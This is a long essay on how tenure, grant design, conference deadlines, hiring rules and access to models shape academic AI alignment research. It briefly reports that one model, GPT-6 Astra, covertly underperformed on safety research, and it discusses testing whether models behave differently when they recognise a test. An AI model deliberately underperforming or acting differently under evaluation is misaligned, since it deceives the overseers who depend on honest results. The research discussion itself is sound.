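*Tenure* is an indefinite appointment that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency, according to the American Association of University Professors' survey of tenure practices (AAUP, 2022). New professors start on the *tenure track*, usually as assistant professors, with a probation that lasts 5.7 years on average. The university then reviews their research, teaching and other service, and either gives them tenure or lets them go. About four in five institutions let people extend the probation for family reasons. Most US academic posts are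 outside this system. In 2019, 63% were part-time or fixed-term, 26.5% were tenured and 10.5% were on the tenure track.

Someone who becomes an assistant professor at 32 may have 35 years of research ahead, but by 38 they need results that a tenure committee can judge. A ten-year project started in the first year would be little more than half finished. This professor's *career horizon* is 35 years, but their *evaluation horizon*, the time until the next decision on whether to keep supporting them, is only six. A tenured professor of 60 has a much shorter career left, but could spend the next ten years on one problem without losing their job. Delaney's examples sort researchers by age or career stage and so rely on the career horizon, but the evaluation horizon matters more to whether someone can safely start a slow project.

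### What changes after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. The study inferred tenure from a change of title from assistant to associate professor, and examined each person's papers from the five years before and the five years after.

On average, professors published more each year until the year before tenure, then stayed close to that peak. Output leveled off at tenure whether they got it six or 14 years after their doctorate, so age alone doesn't explain the change. Output fell after tenure in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but held up in the other ten disciplines, including computer science. Most of those ten work through laboratories, where grants and teams of students keep papers coming. Hardly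 anyone in any discipline stopped publishing.

Alignment research probably contains both patterns, since a group that tests language models works much like a laboratory and a theorist in agent foundations works more like a mathematician. The fall in mathematicians' publications after tenure could mean that they choose harder problems or that they do less research, and a count of papers can't show which.

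To see whether professors changed subject, Tripodi and colleagues linked papers that cited the same earlier work and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one, but nearly all kept at least one old topic. Professors in all 15 disciplines published less often on their old topics after tenure. In laboratory fields, papers on new topics explain much of why total output held steady.

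The researchers also measured novelty by checking whether a paper cited unusual combinations of journals. The share of novel papers rose after tenure. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was in the top 5% by citations for its year and subfield. The share of hits fell after tenure, and the number of hits generally fell too. Professors tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure and their most novel one afterward.

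### Why this is weak evidence that tenure causes risk-taking

One would expect more novelty and fewer hits if secure professors took bigger risks. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi says the results show that tenure allows scientists to take those risks. The paper itself describes the link between tenure and novelty only as a correlation.

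The rise in novelty is small. After allowing for differences between people and between subfields, Tripodi and colleagues found that a paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel if it came after tenure. Among papers in the same journals, the difference was 0.7 points. Novelty rose gradually, without the sharp turn that publication counts took at tenure, so growing experience or larger teams may be the cause.

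Selection could also explain the fall in hits. The main sample contains only people who got tenure, and universities tend to promote people after a run of successful papers. Luck contributes to such runs, so hits would probably become rarer afterwards even if nobody changed how they worked.

Tripodi and colleagues compared these professors with researchers who had similar US doctorates but had either not got tenure, moved to Europe or worked for US government agencies. None of these groups' output changed in the same way. The tenure clock therefore probably affects how much people publish, but the comparison doesn't explain the rise in novelty.

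They also found that when about 5,000 professors started a new topic after tenure, their papers on it were more likely to be hits than their later papers on old topics. This doesn't fit the idea that bolder work simply fails more often. Some of the fall in hits therefore seems to come from old topics running out of good questions. However, the comparison leaves out professors who tried a new topic but failed to publish on it.

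Citation counts may also understate the value of work that takes a long time to matter. Comparing each paper with others from the same year removes the advantage that older papers have, but a paper that is slow to gain citations will still look poor for its first few years. *Interdisciplinarity and Impact* found that papers drawing on more varied and more distant fields got fewer citations in the short run and more in the long run. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* mentions an extreme case, Gregor Mendel's work on plant hybrids, which other scientists overlooked for decades. An alignment theory with a similar history would count as a failure in a study that followed its author for five years.

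But slow recognition is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because novelty doesn't always reduce a paper's citations. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* found that in biomedicine, papers with more citations were also more surprising on average.

### Long funding and tolerance of failure

A cleaner test would give some researchers more security and leave everything else the same. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) comes closer by comparing two ways of funding US biomedical scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder in the field, mostly funds specific projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, funds individual scientists and tells them to take risks.

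| | HHMI investigator | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What the funder selects | A person, who can change direction | A project with defined results |
| What the scientist submits for review | Five best papers and a short plan | A long list of accomplishments |
| Early failure | First review is lenient | Renewal is unforgiving |
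| If support ends | Two more years of funding to wind down | No wind-down period |

HHMI is lenient in practice, as it advertises. It ended support for 15.5% of investigators at the first review and for 28.3% of the remaining investigators at the second. A scientist's achievements predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first.

The stricter system can discourage work like the geneticist Mario Capecchi's. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the projects in his application but advised him to drop a third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he had no strong results in time. Four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

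HHMI appoints scientists who are already successful, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on outside grants, especially from NIH. They used each person's gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier high-impact papers to estimate the chance that HHMI would appoint them. After dropping 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. They then compared the change in each group's output from before the appointments to after, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

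| Type of paper | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Top 1% by citations | 97% more |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The estimate for the least-cited papers uses only the years after appointment, so it does not remove fixed differences between the groups. Of the four estimates, it is still the most informative about risk, because if HHMI had merely picked better scientists, those scientists should have had more successes but not more failures. HHMI investigators also changed subject more, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers.

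The two groups had similar output for the first three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who checked at three years would have concluded that the programme had no effect. An assistant professor who took similar risks from the start might not see the benefits until just before the tenure review.

HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, prestige and detailed advice, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of longer funding. Per dollar, the HHMI scientists published no more papers than the NIH-funded ones. HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The results come from an elite group, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how easily the programme could be expanded.

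### Whether a long grant can replace tenure

Most of the HHMI scientists already had tenure or nearly had it, so their success doesn't show that a long grant would free someone who is years away from a tenure decision. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) looked at this more directly by asking 4,175 US professors to imagine receiving a grant. Myers and Tham randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included riskier projects and faster work.

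Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured professors. Doubling a grant's length raised interest in riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face a review so soon that a few more years of funding make no difference to them. On this evidence, long grants give tenured professors more freedom but are a poor substitute for tenure.

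These answers were about imaginary money, and only 3.3% of the professors contacted completed the survey. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises nearly the opposite result from a study of real European Research Council grants. Early-career winners were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but the grants had no such effect on senior scientists. One possible reason for the difference is that tenure tracks are less common in Europe, so a young scientist with a large grant there may not have a tenure review to prepare for.

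Few funders have tried very long grants. The median grant at the universities in Myers and Tham's survey lasted three years, and grants of more than six years were extremely rare. Professors didn't seem to mind much, since on average they would give up only about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant to make it a year longer. But people whose research needed less money valued extra time more, so small, long grants might suit alignment theorists, who need a salary more than equipment.

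### How little career stage predicts about one person

All these results are averages, and few individuals resemble them. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, collected about 200,000 publications by 2,453 computer science professors in the US and Canada. Average output rose for about five years after hiring, declined slowly for another five and then levelled off. (This looks less steady than the pattern Tripodi and colleagues found in computer science. Part of the reason may be that Way and colleagues adjusted for the growth in how much everyone publishes, so a professor who wrote the same number of papers each year would appear to decline.)

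They then fitted two joined straight lines to the yearly output of each of the 1,091 professors who had been in the job for 10 to 25 years. Only about a fifth had the familiar career of a rapid rise followed by a slow decline. The most common peak was in year five, shortly before most tenure decisions, and 42% of professors peaked within their first six years. But some had their best year at the start and others in the most recent year on record. The data leave out anyone who had quit academia, so the full range of careers is probably wider.

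A funder choosing someone for a ten-year project will therefore learn more from a candidate's record than from their career stage. The funder can still use career stage to work out how soon somebody else could stop the project.

### Who could afford a ten-year alignment project

None of these studies is about alignment, so applying their findings to it is inference. The table gives the estimated chance that different researchers could complete a ten-year project, whether or not it succeeds. Each estimate is the chance that the researcher's support lasts that long multiplied by the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. The 85% figure for support is the share of HHMI investigators who passed their first review, which for most of them meant a second five years of funding. The other figures for support are guesses, based on a 30% chance of tenure for a junior professor who works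 only on the slow project and a 70% chance for one who publishes quicker work first.

| Researcher | Chance that support lasts | Chance of finishing, ten-year median wait for AI | Chance of finishing, three-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Nearly 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Researcher on an HHMI-style grant | 85% | 42% | 8% |
| Junior professor who starts now | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Junior professor who starts after tenure, in six years | 70% | 23% | 2% |
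| PhD student | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The tenured professor is in the best position to take on the project, followed by the researcher on the long grant. On these guesses, a junior professor should wait for tenure if the median time until AI is longer than about five years. With shorter timelines, waiting uses up too much of the remaining time, but the chance of finishing is low even if they start immediately. A junior professor could also work on the first steps part-time while publishing enough other work to pass the tenure review.

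This is a problem for the proposal to give long-timeline work to young researchers. In Tripodi and colleagues' sample, 85% of people got tenure between six and 14 years after their doctorate. For a student who finishes a PhD in 2032, that would be between 2038 and 2046, no earlier than Ord's median date for transformative AI. A student who waits for tenure before taking on slow problems will probably be too late, even on a fairly long timeline.

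The student has a better chance as part of someone else's project. If a tenured professor leads a ten-year programme, it can continue after any one student leaves, and each student can take a step small enough for a thesis. Professors already hand over much of the work early in their careers. Way and colleagues found that 70% of them were first author on a smaller share of their papers in years four to six than in the first three. The first author is usually the person who does most of the research. But the people who take over this work don't have the professor's job security. If a student needs quick results to get the next job, the professor may have to do the riskiest steps personally.

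Tenured professors from other fields may be hard to recruit full-time. Nearly all continue an old topic after tenure, so a funder should expect to get only part of a professor's attention, at least at first. The small rise in novelty also suggests that security alone doesn't lead many people to take on long, uncertain projects. A funder would do better to look for tenured professors who already want to work on alignment theory, and pay for their students and time. If Myers and Tham are right, these are also the people whose choices a longer grant would affect most.

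A funder who wants junior researchers to work on slow problems may have to pay for the job as well as the project. One option is a post outside the tenure system with ten years of salary, a lenient review after five years, and two years' notice if the support ends. This would copy the parts of HHMI's programme that protect people from early failure. It would also cost much more per person than a normal grant, so it makes sense only for people the funder would trust to choose their own questions.

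Tenure is becoming less secure in some places. The AAUP found that 58% of four-year institutions with tenure review professors after they get it, and at about 27% such a review can lead to dismissal. In *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years*, Greenberg (2026) reports that Auburn University's trustees adopted a six-year review cycle in November, after a new Alabama law required public universities to have a post-tenure review policy. Auburn will refer professors it rates "unsatisfactory" for dismissal. A ten-year project there will span at least one review, and more often two. In *Utah Legislative Audit Suggests Reducing Tenure Protections*, Quinn (2026) reports that Utah's legislative auditor recommended in October that lawmakers consider making it easier to fire tenured professors. An alignment researcher choosing between universities should therefore ask how each one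 reviews professors after tenure, and what it counts as satisfactory progress on a project that has not yet produced results.

Protection from review also makes it easier to keep pursuing a bad idea. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied computer scientists before and after deep learning transformed their field in the early 2010s. Those who kept to their established topics and methods published more papers than those who adapted, both before and after the change, but persistence did not have the same positive association with impact. A researcher whose approach had become outdated could therefore have taken steady publication as a sign that it still worked. Someone with ten years of funding for alignment theory would need regular criticism from people who understand the work, and would be more likely to listen if admitting a mistake didn't put the funding at risk.

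## What publishing cycles and access to models let academics do

Even a tenured professor depends on students who need publications. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, each with a fixed deadline followed by months of review. This calendar and a university group's access to the models that companies build both affect which alignment projects the group can take on.

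### From idea to conference

Suppose that in July 2026 a doctoral student thinks of a way to test whether a newly released model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. The student spends the summer on experiments and submits the paper to AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. The dates for this first submission come from AISTATS. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives the dates for a second submission, to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

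| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | The student has the idea |
| 6 October 2026 | The student submits to AISTATS and posts a preprint |
| 16 November 2026 | The reviews arrive |
| 23 November to 3 December 2026 | The student answers the reviewers |
| 20 January 2027 | AISTATS rejects the paper |
| 22 January 2027 | The student submits it to ICML |
| 31 July to 6 August 2027 | If ICML accepts the paper, the student presents it in Rio de Janeiro |

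The rejection comes only two days before the next deadline, but the reviews arrive in November, so the student has more than nine weeks to fix what the reviewers criticised.

A rejected paper will probably fail on its second attempt too. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of the 24,661 papers submitted to its main track this year, or 26.6%. In 2025 it accepted 3,260 of 12,107, or 26.9%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, so the acceptance rate barely changed while submissions doubled. If every attempt had a 26.6% chance, a paper would have a 46% chance of getting in within two attempts and 60% within three. At the pace of AISTATS, three rounds of review take more than ten months. Papers differ in quality, so a rejection is some evidence that the next attempt will also fail, though a good review can help the student improve the paper.

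Researchers also have to wait to present an accepted paper. The ICML 2026 submission deadline was 28 January, according to DataFunTalk's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*, and the conference opened on 6 July, more than five months later.

### Slow reviews and frequent deadlines

Slow review harms short-timeline work most. By August 2027 the company will probably have replaced the model the student tested, and the finding may not hold for the new one. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost none of the covert underperformance on safety research that GPT-6 Astra later showed, so a careful paper about Sol would have misled readers about Astra. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article about the field in 2025, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research. He compares three months at the frontier to three years in the rest of the world.

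Preprints, which authors post publicly before review, remove much of this delay. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviews papers anonymously but lets authors post preprints under their own names. In the example, a company's safety team could read the student's results in October 2026, ten months before the talk in Rio. Adam Gleave told Transformer that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

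But a preprint takes as long to write as any other paper. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can’t be standing around writing." A private report to the company would be quicker, but it would do less for the student's career.

Academics also spend time reviewing each other's papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of 28,000 to review them. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, nearly always unpaid.

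After posting a preprint, the student is still waiting for an independent check, and AI has made it less clear who does the checking. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to either a ban on AI or a policy that allowed limited use. Among reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey, 22.5% admitted using AI anyway. The policy had almost no effect on which papers were accepted, so there is no sign that allowing limited AI use changed the standard, though the experiment can't show whether either group's decisions were right.

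Frequent deadlines are a problem for long-timeline work. AISTATS, ICML and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), the main American conference on theoretical computer science, all have deadlines within 16 weeks of one another this winter. Researchers with slow projects can let deadlines pass, but they may miss out on jobs and funding as a result. ICLR lists helping institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power among the purposes of peer review, because the real impact of research is often visible only years later. Students who need a job before the impact of their work is clear have good reason to choose projects that will be ready for the next deadline.

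Computer scientists complained about this before AI could write papers. In *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow repeats a saying he heard from a colleague, "Deans can't read but they can count," and describes young researchers publishing "the least publishable unit", work just good enough for a conference to accept.

Some researchers now submit unfinished papers. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) checked and listed 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 that either contained instructions to replace made-up results with real measurements before submitting or had blanks where results should have been. These are a tiny part of the roughly 60,000 submissions ICLR received, and Shah doesn't claim to know whether the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone.

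Researchers can avoid conference deadlines by submitting to journals. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and two others accept papers all year, and NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, invited 88 of their papers to this December's meeting. A theorist can therefore submit a three-year project when it is ready and still present it to a large audience. But 88 papers is very few compared with the 6,552 at ICML, and year-round submission doesn't help a student whose funding ends before the project does.

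Universities therefore often move too slowly for short-timeline work and don't allow enough time for long-timeline work. Projects lasting six months to two years probably suit them best. Such projects have to address something that will still matter after several new models have come out, such as a testing method that works on any model, and produce a result before the student needs a job.

### The dispute over what academics do best

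*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universities should do much more alignment research. It raises the concern that the field has too many high-level ideas and risks building "castles in the air". Writing for peer review forces researchers to turn a general worry into a solvable problem, and lets them find out fairly quickly whether they have solved it. Universities also have experienced mentors, and the public relies on them to tell science from quackery.

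One commenter argued that the AI safety community has a comparative advantage in identifying the right problem, while academics have one in solving a problem once somebody has defined it. On this view, the community should create alignment's equivalent of ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, and leave academics to build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

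Another commenter, Steven, doubted that academics have this advantage. He said mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reply was that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but studying the internals of a company's model requires the model itself.

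A third commenter, Simon, made the main case against academia. He argued that researchers who have to publish will work on what they can do with current systems and neglect longer, more uncertain work. He also expected them to pick subproblems they can solve quickly, whether or not those contain the hard part of alignment. Simon thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten. The essay's author accepted that some researchers would optimise for the wrong thing, but thought this was better than being unable to measure progress.

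The disagreement depends on whether anyone can divide alignment into problems small enough to publish and close enough to the real one. If so, universities can put thousands of capable people to work on them. If not, publishing will reward researchers for leaving out whatever makes alignment hard. A fourth commenter, Lukas, suspected that anyone who can simplify the problem usefully may already have done the hardest part. In theoretical work, the lack of an agreed target for proofs supports his view. The essay's case is stronger for testing, because a question like "does this model behave differently when it recognises a test?" is already precise enough for a doctoral student to answer.

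Steven also distinguished persuading existing academics to work on AI safety from persuading safety researchers to become academics. The author agreed that the best place to do a project depends on the person and the work. Steven's distinction matters a great deal when time is short, because a professor with a laboratory could start on a safety problem next month, whereas a student would need about ten years to become a professor first.

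### How much academics already contribute

In 2020, a doctoral student tried to estimate how much alignment benefits from academics who are mostly working on something else. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and calculates what share of their work is relevant:

Relevant share = *C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*

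*C* is the share of their work that makes AI more capable, and *S* is the share that makes current systems safer. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities work that also makes current systems safer. *SL* is the fraction of work on current safety that will also help align AGI.

All four values are the essay author's guesses. If there are 90,000 academics, *C* is 80%, *S* is 5%, and *CS* and *SL* are both 10%, the relevant share is 1.3%, equivalent to 1,170 people. The author assumes that their work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which leaves the equivalent of 234 dedicated researchers. For comparison, a review of the field in 2019 included about 110 AI researchers, most of them connected to the effective altruism community.

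Buck, a commenter, thought the 80% discount was far too small because alignment probably needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Buck guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value. With the illustrative figures above, that would make academic work about 96% less effective instead of 80%. Buck also noted that the essay lists nine academic contributions from two decades, then describes two ideas from the safety community in the previous year or so as more significant than any of them. The author replied that the nine were only examples they had happened to come across.

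The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the discount, which nobody has measured. Another commenter expected the discount to grow, because as AI research splits into more branches, a smaller share of it will be close to alignment unless alignment becomes one of the field's main concerns. Alignment may now be becoming one. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students.

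The essay's conclusion also depends on timelines. Someone who expects AGI very soon should do something other than climb the academic ladder, even if academia suits the problem well. But someone who expects AGI to take 100 years can think universities are very inefficient and still expect them to contribute a lot.

### Autonomy inside and outside companies

Academics have more freedom to choose their questions than company researchers, but they earn less. Transformer reports that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers having space for research with no commercial application, but suspects that it is harder now to stay insulated from commercial pressure. An anonymous former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched OpenAI's papers for anything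 unflattering. Researchers might not start a project if they expected the company to block the paper.

Professors can publish without a company's permission, but they need funding. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so many researchers rely on a few donors, often with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor named in Transformer's article, Coefficient Giving, has provided more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) If several university groups depend on the same donor, they may end up working on the same ideas.

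Academics with other funding can be useful because they are outsiders. Some researchers who study language processing said that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. According to a critical paper quoted in Transformer, researchers who already worry about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. Someone with no stake in the result could repeat the experiment. This takes weeks or months, which suits a doctoral student, although the priority rule gives the student little credit for it.

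### Which questions need a frontier model

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a state-of-the-art language model on a few graphics processors (GPUs). By 2025, according to Transformer, a frontier model required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. No university group can match that, but many alignment questions can be answered without training a frontier model. The table sorts some typical questions by what a researcher needs to answer them.

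| Question | What it requires | What a university group can do |
|---|---|---|
| What would a proof of safety have to show? | Time and good theorists | All of it |
| Does a released model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Paid use of the model | Most of it, after release |
| Which parts of a model produce a certain behaviour? | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Study models whose weights are public |
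| Which training tasks taught a model to cheat? | Training data, earlier versions of the model and a lot of computing | Repeat the effect in a small model |
| Is the company's next model safe to release? | The unreleased model | Nothing without the company's agreement |

The questions near the bottom are mostly short-timeline work, and the one at the top is long-timeline work. Limited access therefore pushes academics towards slower problems, while deadlines push them towards faster ones. The two pressures leave the most room in the second and third rows, where a university group may do well if its findings carry over to the models that companies are about to release.

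Moving to a company doesn't guarantee better access to models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees say they have little more access than academics. A student considering a company job for this reason should ask which models the team can use, whether it can see their weights and training data, and how much computing power each person gets.

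Krueger also said that work without model access can feel less relevant. That feeling could lead people to leave problems that don't need a frontier model, including most of alignment theory. It would be a poor reason for a theorist to move to a company, since they would give up autonomy for access they don't need.

Even theorists now have a reason to want the best models, because AI can help with their research. Fortnow asks whether universities that judge AI-assisted papers are partly rewarding access to more expensive models. The organisers of ICLR 2027 offered authors free comments on their drafts from a Google model, partly so that everyone would have access to a capable one (*Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026). After a similar offer at ICML, 35.4% of the theory authors who responded said the tool had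 found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of the experimental authors said it had prompted new experiments.

This kind of feedback reaches authors before the deadline, whereas AISTATS reviews take six weeks. It could spare the student in the example a rejection. But the ICLR offer lasted only from 11 to 18 September, so it helped people with a finished draft far more than those who needed a strong model throughout a three-year project.

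### New rules for a flood of papers

AI has made it much easier to produce a paper that looks publishable. According to STOC, ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC's own 2025 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800. The STOC committee worries that people can now make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them, and then can't answer questions about their own results.

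STOC therefore adopted several experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may author more than five submissions, and the papers and their authors' names are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. For each paper, an author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

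The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about twice the usual number. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules, but a limit of five papers per author could not have done much to reduce submissions from people who each submit one or two. ICLR's new limit of 20 would also affect few authors, since fewer than 0.2% submitted more than that in 2026.

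Where the five-paper limit applies, it could favour slow projects a little, because a professor with only five submissions has less reason to use one on a minor result. It could also hurt students. If a professor has eight students, each with a paper to submit, three of them must wait or leave the professor's name off. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, raises this worry about students with active advisors. It also points out that authors used to submit preliminary results and extend them before publication. Now that submissions are public, some authors may hold a paper back until it is complete, which would favour slower work, while others may use AI to finish it faster.

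A new ICLR rule lets each person submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, although some were excellent. Under this rule, someone who has just finished a short safety fellowship and wants to submit several papers will need a qualified co-author on all but one of them, and universities have many such researchers. ICLR admits that the rule gives qualified researchers a reason to sell or give the use of their names to papers they didn't work on.

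### Whether reading fewer papers would protect slow projects

Conference rules don't remove the larger incentive to publish many papers if employers still count them. Fortnow's post reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three works produced since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand these works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

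A simple model shows how this could change a young researcher's choice. A researcher has four years before applying for jobs. A quick project takes six months and always produces a paper, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A slow project takes two and a half years and produces either a paper of quality 2 or nothing. The researcher can write eight quick papers, or write three and attempt the slow project. The table gives the average total quality of the papers that the committee reads.

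| What the committee reads | Eight quick papers | Three quick papers, slow project fails | Three quick papers, slow project succeeds | Chance of success that makes the slow project worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 | None is high enough |
| The best three papers | 2.33 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 48% |
| The best paper | 0.89 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 11% |

If the committee reads everything, the slow project harms the researcher's prospects even when it succeeds. Letting candidates submit only three papers makes the project a reasonable gamble only if it has about an even chance of working. Quick papers beyond the third still help, because someone who writes eight can submit the best three. A limit of one protects slow projects much better. Fortnow asked candidates for a single paper when he was a department chair, though he isn't sure that his colleagues always read it.

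Limiting committees to a researcher's best three papers becomes more valuable as AI speeds up routine work. If quick papers took three months instead of six and the slow project still took two and a half years, the slow project should be worthwhile under this limit at a 35% chance of success instead of 48%, because the researcher could write six quick papers in the remaining time and would already have three fairly good ones. A committee that counts papers would penalise the slow project more than before, since it would take as long as ten quick papers instead of five.

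The model assumes the committee can tell that the slow paper is twice as good. That may be difficult in alignment theory, particularly if nobody on the committee works on it. A blackboard talk would help, and so would letting candidates submit an unfinished manuscript as one of their three works. A researcher whose ten-year programme is going well could then show what the first four years have achieved.

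Many European institutions already do something similar. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that German and Dutch funders also judge applicants on a small selection. She concludes that early-career researchers who want these jobs should care only about their top three papers. But she says only one or two of the jobs she applied for used this format, and some committee members still count papers until a colleague reminds them not to. Her account shows that the rule is workable but gives no evidence that people hired under it take on longer projects.

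In the United States the proposal is voluntary, and its exemption for work from before July 2026 helps people with long publication records. A student who started a PhD this autumn will have at most three papers that count, and may compete with someone who has three that count and ten older ones. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student in mathematics, asks employers to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they value. That would help anyone deciding whether to start a slow project, because they can't safely plan around a rule that future employers haven't announced.

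Academic plans also depend on the job market. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* expects the strongest theory students to find good positions, but reports that many less wealthy universities have cut or frozen hiring. It advises candidates to discuss AI in their research and teaching statements, since departments need people to teach new AI courses. Alignment theorists may therefore have an advantage over other theorists. But when jobs are scarce, a failed slow project does more damage to a career, because there are fewer second chances.

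The theory faculty's proposal covers only hiring. A researcher hired in 2028 on the strength of three papers will face a tenure review in about 2034, and the proposal doesn't stop the tenure committee from judging them by how many papers they have published.

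## When the assignment justifies work a researcher already preferred

Researchers' own tastes can affect their choice of work as much as deadlines and tenure reviews do, and are harder to notice. The assignment rule relies on three guesses: when transformative AI will arrive, how productive the person would be in each kind of work, and how much good the work would do. Nobody can check the first guess until transformative AI arrives. The researcher can check the second only by doing both kinds of work for months, and may never learn whether the third was right. If people bias their guesses towards the answers they want, someone who likes theory will usually find that the rule assigns them to theory, whether or not they would do the most good there.

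Suppose that among researchers who prefer theory, the rule assigns theory to 90% of those who belong there and to 60% of those who would do more good elsewhere. A researcher who starts out 50% confident that they belong in theory should become only 60% confident if the rule assigns them to it. If the rule assigns them to testing, the less welcome result, their confidence should fall to 20%, a change three times as large.

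### How small changes reverse the answer

Consider an invented researcher who could either test current models or work on alignment theory, and who would enjoy theory more. As in the earlier examples, testing counts only if AI arrives within three years, and theory counts only if it arrives later. The choice then depends on one ratio:

Value of theory ÷ value of testing = (chance of late AI ÷ chance of early AI) × *F* ÷ *L*

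*F* is fit, meaning how many times more productive the researcher would be in theory than in testing. *L* is how many times more good the same amount of useful work does if AI comes early than if it comes late. The researcher's first guesses are a 50% chance of early AI, an *F* of 2 and an *L* of 3. The ratio is 0.67, so testing is worth 1.5 times as much as theory. The table shows how much each guess would have to change, with the others held fixed, for theory to be worth more.

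| Guess | First value | Theory wins if the value is | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI | 50% | below 40% | 10% to 65% |
| *F*, the advantage in fit | 2 | above 3 | 1 to 4 |
| *L*, the advantage in leverage | 3 | below 2 | 1.4 to 4.6 |

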